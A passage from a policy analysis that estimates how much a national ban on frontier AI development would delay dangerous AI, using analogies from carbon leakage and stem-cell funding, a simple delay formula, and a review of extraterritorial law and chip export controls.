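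Most models of the whole economy still showed some leakage with a border carbon adjustment, probably because the adjustment doesn't keep fuel from getting cheaper. A charge on imported steel cannot stop another country from burning the coal that Europe no longer buys. The measure is also politically risky. Branger and Quirion note that it could encourage countries to join the coalition or start a trade war with those that suspect protectionism. The EU's version took effect in 2026, too recently for the after-the-fact studies to cover it.

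A border adjustment works on producers who want to sell in the regulated market and whose goods pass through customs. Model weights can cross a border over the internet, and a government that wants ASI for military power doesn't need to sell anything. Rules on which foreign models may be sold at home would therefore affect only commercial developers.

The fuel effect has a closer parallel in AI, since a ban could leave chips without buyers at home and make them cheaper abroad. Unlike coal, however, the best AI chips come from a handful of companies, which need US government permission to sell in many countries.

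The European carbon-pricing results are weak evidence that an AI ban would push little development abroad. A carbon price raises a factory's costs but lets it keep running, whereas a ban on frontier development leaves a company no legal way to continue at home, so it has a much stronger reason to leave.

### The US limit on stem-cell funding

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any type of cell in the body. Researchers first isolated them in 1998 through derivation, a process that destroys an embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory) that already existed. Scientists could still derive new lines with private or state money. The restriction lasted until March 2009.

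Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the effect of the 2001 US limits on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research. They counted how many papers, in the US and elsewhere, cited the field's most important early papers each year. For comparison, they did the same for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that scientists discovered at about the same time and that the policy did not affect. American output after 2001 was 35 to 40 percent below the level they would have expected without the policy. Most of the shortfall occurred between 2001 and 2003, and the US recovered between 2004 and 2007. Elite universities, which found other funding, and Americans who worked with foreign partners led the recovery.

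*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted publications over a longer period and found no significant effect on the total. It grouped other countries by whether their rules on the research were flexible or constrained. The table gives shares of the world's papers from roughly 1999 to 2010.

| Authors' country | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem-cell research | RNA interference |
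|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with constrained rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two findings are compatible. Vakili and colleagues found that only 42 of the 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells published by 2010 appeared in the five years after the 1998 breakthrough, so a large percentage loss in those early years barely changes the total.

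State governments filled much of the gap in federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, with $250 million in 2007 alone. After 2005, publications grew quickly in states that funded the research early, such as California and Massachusetts, and fell in states that never did. Much of the displaced work moved within the US, and some moved abroad through collaboration. Almost 30 percent of American papers on embryonic stem cells had foreign co-authors. Americans worked with partners in countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as with partners in countries with restrictive rules, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields.

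The policy had a stronger effect on the work it targeted. Moon and Cho, whose 2014 study Vakili and colleagues discuss, found that the American share of derivation research declined significantly, while countries with flexible policies expanded their derivation work, particularly between 2002 and 2005. In separate interviews, researchers in China, India and Brazil said they saw American reluctance as their chance to make a difference in the field.

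The bottom row of the table is a better guide to an actual ban, since constrained countries such as Germany typically made research on embryonic stem cells illegal. The constrained countries' share of the papers was less than half their share in the comparison fields. This doesn't prove that the work moved to flexible countries. Shares add up to about 100 percent, so the flexible countries' share would have risen even if they had published no additional papers.

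The evidence on migration is thinner. Aaron Levine, a policy researcher, surveyed American scientists for *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006). According to excerpts in the California Stem Cell Report (2006), a blog, stem-cell scientists were significantly more likely than other biomedical scientists to have received a job offer in the previous twelve months, especially from abroad. The offers came disproportionately from places with permissive rules. In *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* (2010), Levine also found that permissive rules helped to predict which countries stem-cell scientists preferred. But scientists may not act on offers or preferences, and changes in state law seem to have had only a small effect on where they actually relocated.

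Like stem-cell research, AI has scarce experts whom foreign institutions want to hire, and AI experts can collaborate across borders even more easily. But stem-cell researchers could continue legally at home if they found another source of money, which is how American stem-cell research recovered. A ban on frontier AI development would remove that option, while a limit on federal funding would hardly affect AI companies because they rely on private investors.

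### Conditions that made leakage large or small

Leakage was fastest where the equipment could be moved. Bitcoin miners had new sites within months, while European factories mostly stayed where they were and their owners made some later investments elsewhere. AI chips can be moved, but the data centers and power supplies they need cannot.

Whether people left also depended on what they could still legally do at home. European factories could pay for permits and stem-cell scientists could apply for state grants, so most had little need to leave. Chinese miners had no legal alternative, and they moved or hid. A ban on frontier development would put companies in a similar position to the miners, but individual researchers would still have plenty of other legal work. This suggests that companies would try harder than their staff to continue abroad.

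Leakage also depends on what others gain by taking over the work. Bitcoin's fixed payout rewarded foreign miners automatically, and cheaper fuel encourages countries outside a climate coalition to burn more of it. In stem-cell research, foreign scientists saw an opportunity and some pursued it. In AI, the gain would depend on how much foreign companies and governments valued being first, and on whether chips became easier to get.

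In the carbon models, adding one large producer to a coalition can reduce leakage far more than adding many small ones. The equivalent for AI would be an agreement between the US and China, which together hold more than 80 percent of the world's AI computing power.

None of the three cases shows what happens when the restricting country also controls the equipment and blocks its export. China might have tried this with mining machines but didn't. Cement kilns are for sale in many countries, and stem-cell laboratories need no equipment that one government could withhold. Control over chips is the main reason to expect less leakage from an American AI ban than from China's mining ban, but these cases provide no evidence of how well it would work.

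## How much delay would be left after leakage?

Nobody has published an estimate of the leakage rate for a national AI ban. Several authors have instead estimated how long Chinese developers would need to catch up if American ones stopped. Most of these estimates are rough judgments.

### Published estimates of the catch-up time

Scher and colleagues' six-month figure for an American pause is roughly the Chinese lag in test scores. Treating that lag as the catch-up time assumes that Chinese developers would keep progressing at the same speed after the Americans stopped.

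In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gave a longer estimate. It puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up with a halted US, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. It concludes that domestic restrictions can gain "at most a year or so", while international agreements could gain years and perhaps decades. The post gives reasons for the one-year estimate but no calculation.

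The economist Li Gan has put the same reasoning into equations. In the model of Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower advances through its own research and also closes a fixed share of its gap to the leader each month by borrowing ideas. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks and there is less left to borrow, so the follower slows down. In the simplest version, where its own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

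lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own progress when the leader halts. If 80 percent of the progress is borrowed, u is 4, and a lead of six months becomes a catch-up time of 12. In a fuller version with growing computing power, the catch-up time is 7.6 months if the follower borrows 41 percent of its progress and six months if it borrows nothing.

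This doesn't confirm the one-year estimate, because Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and used that figure to calculate that China borrows 81 percent of its progress. If the true share is much smaller, the catch-up time is closer to six months.

These estimates also leave out leakage by assuming that the rival gains no engineers, chips or investors because of the ban. They cover only the time until the rival matches the frozen frontier, not the further time it would need to reach ASI.

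### A formula for the delay

The formula below is an original illustration and comes from none of these publications. It has three inputs:

- G is the lead in months.
- T is the number of months of normal progress between the frozen frontier and the dangerous level, or how long the restricted developers would have needed without a ban.
- r is the pace of the best unrestricted developer relative to the normal pace of the frontier. At r = 0.5, it needs two months to make one month of normal progress.

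Without a ban, the dangerous level arrives after T months. With a ban, the best unrestricted developer has to make G + T months of normal progress, which takes (G + T)/r months. So

delay = (G + T)/r − T

With a lead of 6 months and a dangerous level 24 months away, a developer at r = 0.8 needs 30/0.8 = 37.5 months, so the ban delays the danger by 13.5 months. The table gives the delay in months for an American ban and for a joint ban by the US and China, with T = 24 for both.

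| Pace of the best unrestricted developer (r) | US ban, G = 6 | US–China ban, G = 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | 72 |
| 0.8 | 13.5 | 36 |
| 1 | 6 | 24 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 16 |
| 1.5 | −4 | 8 |

A negative delay means that the ban makes the danger arrive sooner. This happens only if r exceeds 1 + G/T, which is 1.25 for the American ban, so the best foreign developer would have to move more than 25% faster than the frontier did before the ban.

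At r = 1 the delay equals the lead, however far away the dangerous level is. At any other pace, a longer T widens the gap between the delay and the lead. If the dangerous level were 60 months away, an American ban would delay it by 22.5 months at r = 0.8 and bring it five months closer at r = 1.2, and the break-even pace would fall to 1.1. Staff of the AI Futures Project give median forecasts between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering. In their example, AI outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks 1.5 years later. If that second milestone is the dangerous level, T is between about 1.5 and 5.5 years, so 24 months is near the short end.

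Leakage accounts for only part of r. Suppose foreign developers would move at 0.8 without any help from the ban and at 1 with the chips, staff and money it frees. Leakage then removes 7.5 of the 13.5 months of delay, or more than half.

### What would raise or lower the pace

The effect of chips on r depends on how much they speed up research. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so quadrupling the computing power doubles the speed. This is a guess, but it allows a rough calculation. The 70 percent more computing power that Chinese developers would get from a tenth of the American chips would speed up their research by about 30 percent. A pace of 0.8 would become 1.04, and the delay from an American ban would fall from 13.5 months to just under five. If export controls instead halved their computing power, the pace would fall to 0.57 and the delay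 would grow to 29 months.

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60 percent more than it would without sanctions. The same budget therefore buys about three eighths less, which under the square-root assumption slows research by about a fifth. But China, like the US, currently divides its chips among many companies. The Chinese government could make up for some of the shortage by concentrating them in one project, and a US ban might give it a reason to try.

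Chip denial also has less effect on research into algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) counted how many of a set of past advances in AI methods would still have been possible under various limits on computing power. It found that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Foreign developers can use offshore compute to get around chip restrictions. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data it illicitly obtained from American developers. If that is true, two sources that the US could try to cut off helped speed up the development of China's best open-weight model.

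Researchers who move to a foreign company would raise its pace. If they raised it from 0.8 to 0.9, the delay would shrink by about four months. A whole company that relocated with its model weights would shorten the delay more, because it would start at the frozen frontier. For that company G is zero, so even at r = 0.8 it would reach the dangerous level only six months later than without a ban. The same applies to a developer that stayed at home and trained its latest model on foreign chips, and to a foreign state that stole the weights. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against state hackers.

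The loss of American know-how would lower the pace, especially if the government also cut off foreign access to existing models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access for everyone, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic has argued that the US could be 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 if it closed the gaps in its chip controls and cracked down on distillation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in these measures. Its estimate also assumes that American development continues. But if the US took these measures and then banned frontier development, a lead of that size would give a delay of 12 to 24 months at r = 1.

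### A ban in both the US and China

If the US and China stop together, the best unrestricted developer is in a third country, and their lead over it could be around two years. The delay is 24 months at r = 1 and 16 months at r = 1.2. The break-even pace rises to 2, so a joint ban would do harm only if a developer there moved more than twice as fast as the frontier does now.

The 24-month estimate of the lead may be far too high, because a developer in a third country could start from Chinese open-weight models. Some companies already build on other developers' work. Axios mentions a Tokyo company that says it can match Mythos by using American models as interchangeable parts.

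But third countries would also be slower, because they have fewer chips. A developer that took over the entire Johor site in Malaysia would have about a third of the computing power that OpenAI uses. Under the square-root assumption, and with equally good engineers, it would reach a pace of about 0.59. A joint ban would then delay the danger by about 27 months even if the lead were only six months, and by about 58 months if the lead were 24 months. Only a project that pooled most of the chips outside the US and China could match OpenAI's computing power, and those chips have many owners. The lack of chips elsewhere may therefore add more to the delay from a joint ban than the two-year lead does.

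### A pace that changes over time

The formula uses one value of r throughout, but a follower that borrows heavily would move quickly at first and then slow down. The table uses Gan's equations to show how much this matters. Gan assumes that the leader halts when AI can fully automate software engineering, 18 months before it would outperform top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and that the follower is six months behind. Gan reports the catch-up times, and the other columns follow from the equations. The last column gives the constant pace that would produce the same delay in the simple formula.

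| Follower | Months to match the frozen frontier | Months to reach the dangerous level | Delay in months | Equivalent r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrows 81% of its progress | 12 | 48 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Keeps pace through its own research | 6 | 24 | 6 | 1 |
| Has the leader's computing power and borrows nothing | 4.4 | 19.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

A follower that depends on the leader catches up within a year and then has nobody to copy. Its own research initially runs at only 13 percent of the speed the leader would have had, though growing computing power gradually speeds it up. The one-year estimate therefore greatly understates the delay for this follower. Even a six-month estimate overstates the delay for a follower with as much computing power as the leader. That follower catches up in less time than the length of the lead because it has more chips now than the leader had at the same stage.

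### AI that speeds up its own research

In Gan's model, research becomes ten times as fast over the 18 months for the same computing power, and the second half of the progress takes only about three months. A follower could therefore seem far from the dangerous level until shortly before reaching it, leaving other governments little time to react. Foreign developers might also speed up their research with American coding models that remain on sale, which would raise r even if they gained nothing from distilling the models.

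Self-improvement also makes T very uncertain. The AI Futures forecasts that Gan cites for the same stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

### A ban that ends early

The formula assumes that the ban lasts until the unrestricted developer reaches the dangerous level. A government might instead lift the ban as soon as a rival caught up, and the AI Futures Project expects the US to be able to speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. The delay would then depend on how fast American companies could resume development.

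Companies would probably progress faster after a pause than before it, because they would keep accumulating chips. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that waits a year can retrace its original path with an eighth of its chips instead of half. If it used half of them, it would finish the remaining 18 months of progress in about 11 months. A 12-month pause would therefore delay the dangerous level by only about five months. The delay would be longer if companies bought fewer chips during the ban.

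### Secret projects

A secret project in the country with the ban would start at the frozen frontier, like a company that left with its weights. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that agree to develop AI slowly. In its model, a company that secretly races gains a lead equal to the time until the others notice, multiplied by the difference in speed. If the others have stopped completely and need 12 months to notice, the cheater is 12 months of progress ahead, and the others can't catch up by racing at the same speed.

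### What governments do with the time

A ban could also give governments time to conclude a treaty. With G = 6, T = 24 and r = 1, they would have 30 months instead of 24 to bring the best unrestricted developer under an agreement. If the treaty took effect in month 28, the ban would have gained far more than six months, because the treaty could hold back ASI for years. The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow an American slowdown out of its own safety concerns. The best unrestricted developer would then be in a third country, and the calculation would have to be redone with a longer lead.

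Safety researchers could use the time too. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries that race at full speed face an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. If the leader pauses for 12 months and gives the freed chips to safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent. If it gives all its chips to customers instead, the chance is 71 percent. These numbers are illustrative and depend on the assumption that the danger ends once one country completes its development. If the other country carries on, the chance of catastrophe stays above 90 percent in all three cases.

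### The input that matters most

The pace r has the largest effect on the delay. Raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 reduces the delay from 13.5 months to one. Across Gan's three cases, r ranges from 0.5 to 1.2, and the delay falls from 36 months to one. By comparison, changing the American lead from eight months to four changes the delay by four months at r = 1, where T has no effect.

There is also less evidence for r than for any other input. Researchers can measure the lead by comparing test scores, and many have tried to forecast T, but the only published basis for r is the judgment that China would need about a year to catch up. With a lead of four to eight months, this implies an average pace between a third and two thirds during the catch-up, but gives no direct information about the pace afterwards. *America First*, an essay from around August 2026, argues that Chinese progress may depend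 so heavily on American models that the US could slow AI progress worldwide by itself. The essay calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American ones.

The pace of Chinese releases after a long interruption in access to American models would provide some evidence, especially if it slowed. But it would show only what happens when rivals lose know-how. How many chips and engineers, and how much money, a ban might send abroad depends on decisions that governments and companies haven't made yet.

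## Which rules would follow a developer across borders?

A banned developer would gain little from using chips and engineers abroad if the ban also applied there. Lawmakers can regulate work in other countries, but only through something their own country controls, such as its citizens, the chips its companies design or access to its customers.

### How far a country's law can reach

International law allows a state to regulate its citizens and companies wherever they are, and foreigners abroad whose conduct threatens its security or has substantial effects on its territory. But a state's police can't make arrests in another country without that country's permission. Congress could make it a crime for an American to train a frontier model in Malaysia, yet prosecutors would usually have to wait for that person to come home. Extradition would rarely help, because most treaties require the act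 to be a crime in both countries.

Congress would also have to state clearly that a ban covers work abroad. The US Supreme Court presumes that federal laws apply only inside the country unless Congress indicates otherwise, and in 2010 it therefore held that the main ban on securities fraud doesn't cover shares bought on foreign exchanges. If an AI ban didn't mention work abroad, a company could argue that a training run on chips in Norway took place there. Prosecutors would answer that the engineers gave the commands in California, and a court might need years to decide.

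The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to extend its criminal law to prohibited activities by its citizens anywhere in the world. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI is vaguer. It requires each party to prevent banned research "by any entity within its jurisdiction", which may or may not include a citizen who works abroad. A country that banned frontier AI development on its own could use the convention's wording to cover its citizens abroad.

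An American rule from October 2022 shows how quickly such a law can work. It barred US citizens, permanent residents and companies from supporting the production of advanced chips in China without a licence. Within days, and without anyone being jailed, the Dutch machine maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers, and the Financial Times reported that the Chinese memory maker YMTC had asked Americans in core positions to leave. But a citizenship rule wouldn't apply to the many foreign researchers at American companies once they had gone home, or to Americans who gave up their citizenship.

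### The companies that Aguirre's pause would cover

The pause in Aguirre's *Appendixes* would apply to companies based in the US, companies that do business there, and companies "using chips manufactured in the US". The first group includes OpenAI, even if it trains in Abu Dhabi. The second would include a French developer with American customers. The third is meant to cover a developer with no other connection to the US, such as a Saudi company that sells only to Saudi ministries but trains on Nvidia chips.

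As worded, the third group would be small. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, most of them in Taiwan. Nvidia designs its chips in California but has them made mostly abroad. US export rules already cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology or software, and a binding version of the pause would need similar wording.

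Aguirre doesn't say whether a foreign subsidiary of an American company counts as "based in the US". Most US sanctions don't apply to foreign subsidiaries, but those on Cuba and Iran cover foreign companies that Americans own or control. A ban would need this broader coverage, because otherwise Google could leave frontier training to a Swiss subsidiary with its own staff and budget.

Governments may resist another country's attempt to apply its rules to companies in their territory. In June 1982 President Reagan forbade foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The French and British governments ordered companies in their countries to deliver anyway, and a Dutch court told an American-owned subsidiary to honour its contract. Reagan lifted the restrictions that November. The EU also forbids its companies to comply with certain US sanctions on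 Cuba and Iran. Yet most large European companies left Iran after the US restored sanctions in 2018, because they had more to lose in the US. A European AI company that depends on American chips and customers would probably make the same choice, unless its government offered to replace both.

Aguirre's second step is narrower than the first. The US would require companies "operating in the US" to register their large training runs, so the Saudi company would no longer have to do anything. He would make up for this with chips that need regular permission from a remote "governor" to work in large clusters. This could keep the chips out of prohibited runs in any country, but robust versions would require new hardware.

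### Helping with banned research

Under Article VIII(4) of the MIRI draft, parties "must not assist, encourage, or share Banned Research". The forms of help it lists include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing and supplying controlled chips. The article binds governments, which would then have to pass laws for their companies and residents.

Scher and colleagues made the list long to cover projects like the one in their example, in which the company, its employee and the chips are in three different countries. If all three countries are parties, the company's country must stop the funding and supervision, the employee's country must stop the research, and the country with the chips must stop the hosting. The project is harder to stop during the interim period, when perhaps only one of the three has such a rule.

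| Only country with the rule | What it can stop | How the project could continue |
|---|---|---|
| The company's | Pay, supervision and the rental contract | A new company in another country takes over |
| The employee's | The employee's work | The company hires someone elsewhere |
| The chips' | Use of the data center | The company rents chips elsewhere |

The company is the hardest of the three to replace because it has the money, the code and the model weights. If the US alone had such a rule, it could stop an American company's project even if the engineers and chips were abroad. If the founders set up a new company in Singapore, the rule would still bar American investors from funding it and American cloud providers from serving it.

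The ban on funding would also stop a parent company from paying for banned research at its Swiss subsidiary. But a subsidiary with enough revenue of its own might not need the parent's money, so lawmakers should also forbid parents to let companies they control do the research. A national law that borrowed the list would have to add large training runs, which the MIRI draft covers in a separate article.

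Help that involves salaries or data center rentals is much easier to detect than teaching, because it leaves bank records, contracts and invoices, most of which an American company keeps in the US. An expert can explain a training method in a private conversation, which may leave no record.

A ban on teaching and publishing would also face constitutional objections in the US. The closest precedent is from 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such a restriction violates free speech. Scher and colleagues point to a narrower tool, the "deemed export" rule, under which an American company needs a licence before it shares controlled technology with a foreigner. The rule applies even inside the US, but it doesn't cover published research.

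### Foreigners who rent chips in a country with a ban

The MIRI draft would let developers in non-parties keep renting chips in member states, because inspectors would monitor those chips and could stop a prohibited training run. Scher and colleagues write that members could go further and forbid non-parties to rent chips or to use AI models online.

Allowing rentals gives other countries access to AI without chips of their own, and it gives inspectors some idea of what those countries' developers are doing. But rented chips can free up unmonitored ones. Suppose a developer in a non-party owns 50,000 chips and needs half of them to serve customers. If it serves those customers from rented chips in a member state, it can use all 50,000 at home for training and finish a run in half the time. Every rented chip would be doing permitted work, so the inspectors would find nothing wrong.

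A ban on rentals would prevent this, but it would also push non-parties to build their own data centers. Such a ban makes more sense against a country known to be training large models than against one that only wants chatbots for its civil service. A country that acted before any treaty would have no international inspectors to rely on, so its cloud providers would have to check customers and watch for large training runs themselves.

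### The American rule on remote access

The US has recently started to regulate the rental of chips in other countries. In October 2023 it barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but the rule didn't expressly mention companies that only rent computing time. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the US government now maintains that the rule has always covered such rentals, which may surprise companies that have built businesses on renting chips.

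A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, took effect on November 19, 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center that will give "a significant volume of computing power" to a company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data center in Malaysia takes on such a customer two years later, its operator needs a licence then, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips.

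The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the export rules' measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a customer reaches the limit with about 760 of them. At the speed assumed for the foreign data centers, 760 chips would complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 38 days and one of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over a year. The rule would cover a rental like the one in Malaysia in 2025, with about 2,400 chips, but not a developer that trained a small model slowly on fewer chips. It counts separate data centers together if they share a workload, so a developer couldn't avoid it by splitting one run between several sites.

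The rule relies on exporters to check customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters should obtain records showing whether a data center's customers have Chinese owners. If the data center doesn't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that an exporter who gets no satisfactory answer is presumed to know of a violation. Operators with existing Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

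An American developer that wanted to escape a ban at home could ignore nearly all of this. The restriction on rentals depends on where the customer's parent company is, so it would not cover OpenAI, whose parent is in San Francisco. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients with American headquarters if the supplier files reports. Lawmakers could adapt the rule to a ban by basing it on what the customer does with the chips. A licence requirement for any training run above the ban's limit would cover American, Chinese and Emirati customers, and founders could not avoid it by registering a new parent company in Singapore.

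The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The Bureau had previously advised that companies could sell computing capacity without a licence because they ship nothing to the customer, and it supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it the power to require one. WilmerHale doubts that the Bureau can impose every part of the rule without such a law. Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers* reports that the House passed the bill in January 2026 but the Senate has not. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported in early December that several lawmakers wanted to attach it and related proposals to the annual defence bill. Unless it is enacted first, the bill lapses in January with the current Congress. A ban passed by Congress could include this power.

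The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June, would place a weaker duty on cloud providers. IANS' *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes it as letting providers report suspected misuse voluntarily. A provider that earns hundreds of millions of dollars from one customer's training run has little reason to do so. By contrast, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires Chinese buyers of certain American chips to screen customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

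Suppliers can go further than the law. Mint reports that Nvidia has told customers it won't sell chips to anyone who rents more than half of their graphics processors to Chinese companies. Nvidia could set a similar limit to support a ban, but a 50 percent limit would still let a large data center lease tens of thousands of chips to a prohibited project. Nvidia's influence is also shrinking. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites a JPMorgan estimate that Nvidia's share of future computing deals with leading AI developers has fallen to 39 percent, from more than 80 percent in 2023–2025. But the developers are mostly turning to their own chips or to American competitors such as Google and Broadcom, so Washington would lose less influence than Nvidia.

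### Keeping half of the chips at home

The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published in January 2025, would have limited how much computing power American companies could build abroad. Large data center operators could have applied for a general authorisation to install advanced chips in most countries without separate licences. In return, they would have had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the US and 18 close allies, and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. Those headquartered in the US would also have had to keep at least half there.

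Most of the framework's requirements were to begin on May 15, 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration announced that month that it would rescind the framework, never enforced it, and formally removed it in the November 2026 rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rescission also removed the framework's export control on the weights of advanced models. That control would have been useful for a ban because it covered some weights that companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

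The 50 percent requirement would have prevented a company from moving all its computing power abroad, but not from doing a prohibited training run there. A company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about what OpenAI uses, could have kept 850,000 of them in Norway, one of the 18 allies. Those could finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 17 days. Even the 7 percent limit would have allowed 119,000 in Malaysia, enough for the same run in about four months.

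The requirement also applied to the owners of data centers, and most frontier developers rent theirs. OpenAI could have used a foreign company's chips without affecting its own share. To close this gap, a government would have to count the chips a developer uses, wherever they are and whoever owns them.

A home-compute requirement would mostly be useful as a deterrent, because a company that trained a prohibited model abroad would risk losing the American data centers it still needed to serve existing customers. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, since large data centers are visible and companies report their spending to investors. But the requirement would work only while companies needed American permission to buy chips, and host countries would object to a rule that limited their share of the industry.

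### Refusing to admit models trained abroad

A country could bar companies from selling or running models built under weaker rules. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes that countries hosting AI systems limit the total computation behind any model's output. A company could then train a model above the limit in a country without a ban, but it could not legally run the model on servers in a country with a ban. The essay's *Appendixes* would also require powerful models to have approval from national authorities "wherever the model can be used", so a developer would need permission from each country where it had users.

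Such rules apply regardless of corporate structure. The regulator needs to know how many FLOP were used to train a model, but not whether the model came from a subsidiary, a relocated company or a foreign rival. The number is hard to verify, however, because regulators can't determine it from the weights and a foreign developer could understate it. Regulators could demand records and refuse a model whose developer would not provide them.

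In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese company DeepSeek how it used Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its best model, and anyone in Italy could still download them.

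Even a perfect market-access rule would not stop a company from training a model it never intended to sell. Aguirre criticises the EU's AI Act for preventing the deployment of dangerous systems in the EU but not their development. A developer that expects ASI to be worth more than all its current sales could accept exclusion from the American market for a few years. A stronger rule would exclude all of a company's products if it trained a prohibited model anywhere, which would threaten its existing revenue but still have no effect on a government project.

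### How well such rules have worked

Countries have enforced their rules abroad most successfully against companies that need something from them. The French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in an American court in 2014 and paid almost $9 billion for handling dollar transactions for Sudan, Iran and Cuba. It had little choice, since a large bank needs access to dollars. European data protection authorities have fined the American facial-recognition company Clearview AI tens of millions of euros, but it is not known to have paid. Clearview has no office in the EU and little reason to open one.

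Penalties can also come too late. From August 2020 the US required a licence to sell Huawei foreign-made parts that depended on American technology. Two of the three big hard drive makers stopped selling to Huawei, but the third, Seagate, continued for about a year and shipped more than seven million drives. In April 2023 it agreed to pay a $300 million penalty. An AI company that broke a ban on the same timetable could complete two large training runs before it stopped, and keep the weights while officials worked on the case.

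The most relevant recent case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, and American agents inspected its sites with Singapore's police. The criminal investigation was still under way in November 2026. Cutting off supplies took about a year or more, and any punishment will take longer.

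Gathering evidence was only part of the reason for the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. Governments also bargain with such rules. In September 2025 the US extended its controls on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries, and in November, after a trade truce with China, it suspended the extension for a year (Federal Register, 2025). A president who disliked a ban could likewise leave its foreign provisions unenforced.

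Investigators working abroad depend on the host country's help. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter limits on chips, and Malaysia has promised that it "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls". Its officials are investigating whether chips left the country. If an American company trained a prohibited model in Johor, the chips would stay in Malaysia, which has no AI ban for the company to break.

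## Can export controls keep enough chips out of countries that have not joined?

A country without a ban has no reason to stop a foreign company's training run, but it can't host one without chips. Export controls can therefore affect AI development where a national ban has no legal force. The US already uses them against China, so there is a record to judge them by.

### Why the plans rely on chips

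Researchers can carry their knowledge across borders, and companies can send model weights over the internet. But AI chips must be made in factories, and very few companies can make them. MIRI's team expects that many of the problems non-parties could cause would disappear if those countries didn't have the chips. The table shows who supplies the main steps of chip production.

| Step | Main suppliers | Home country |
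|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia | United States |
| Making the processors | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Building the lithography machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| Making high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

Scher and colleagues add that probably only two or three factories can run the manufacturing process that most AI chips need. A coalition could therefore monitor production at a few sites. But the United States acting alone would control only part of the supply chain. It would need Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea to cooperate, or have to rely on its rules for foreign products made with American technology.

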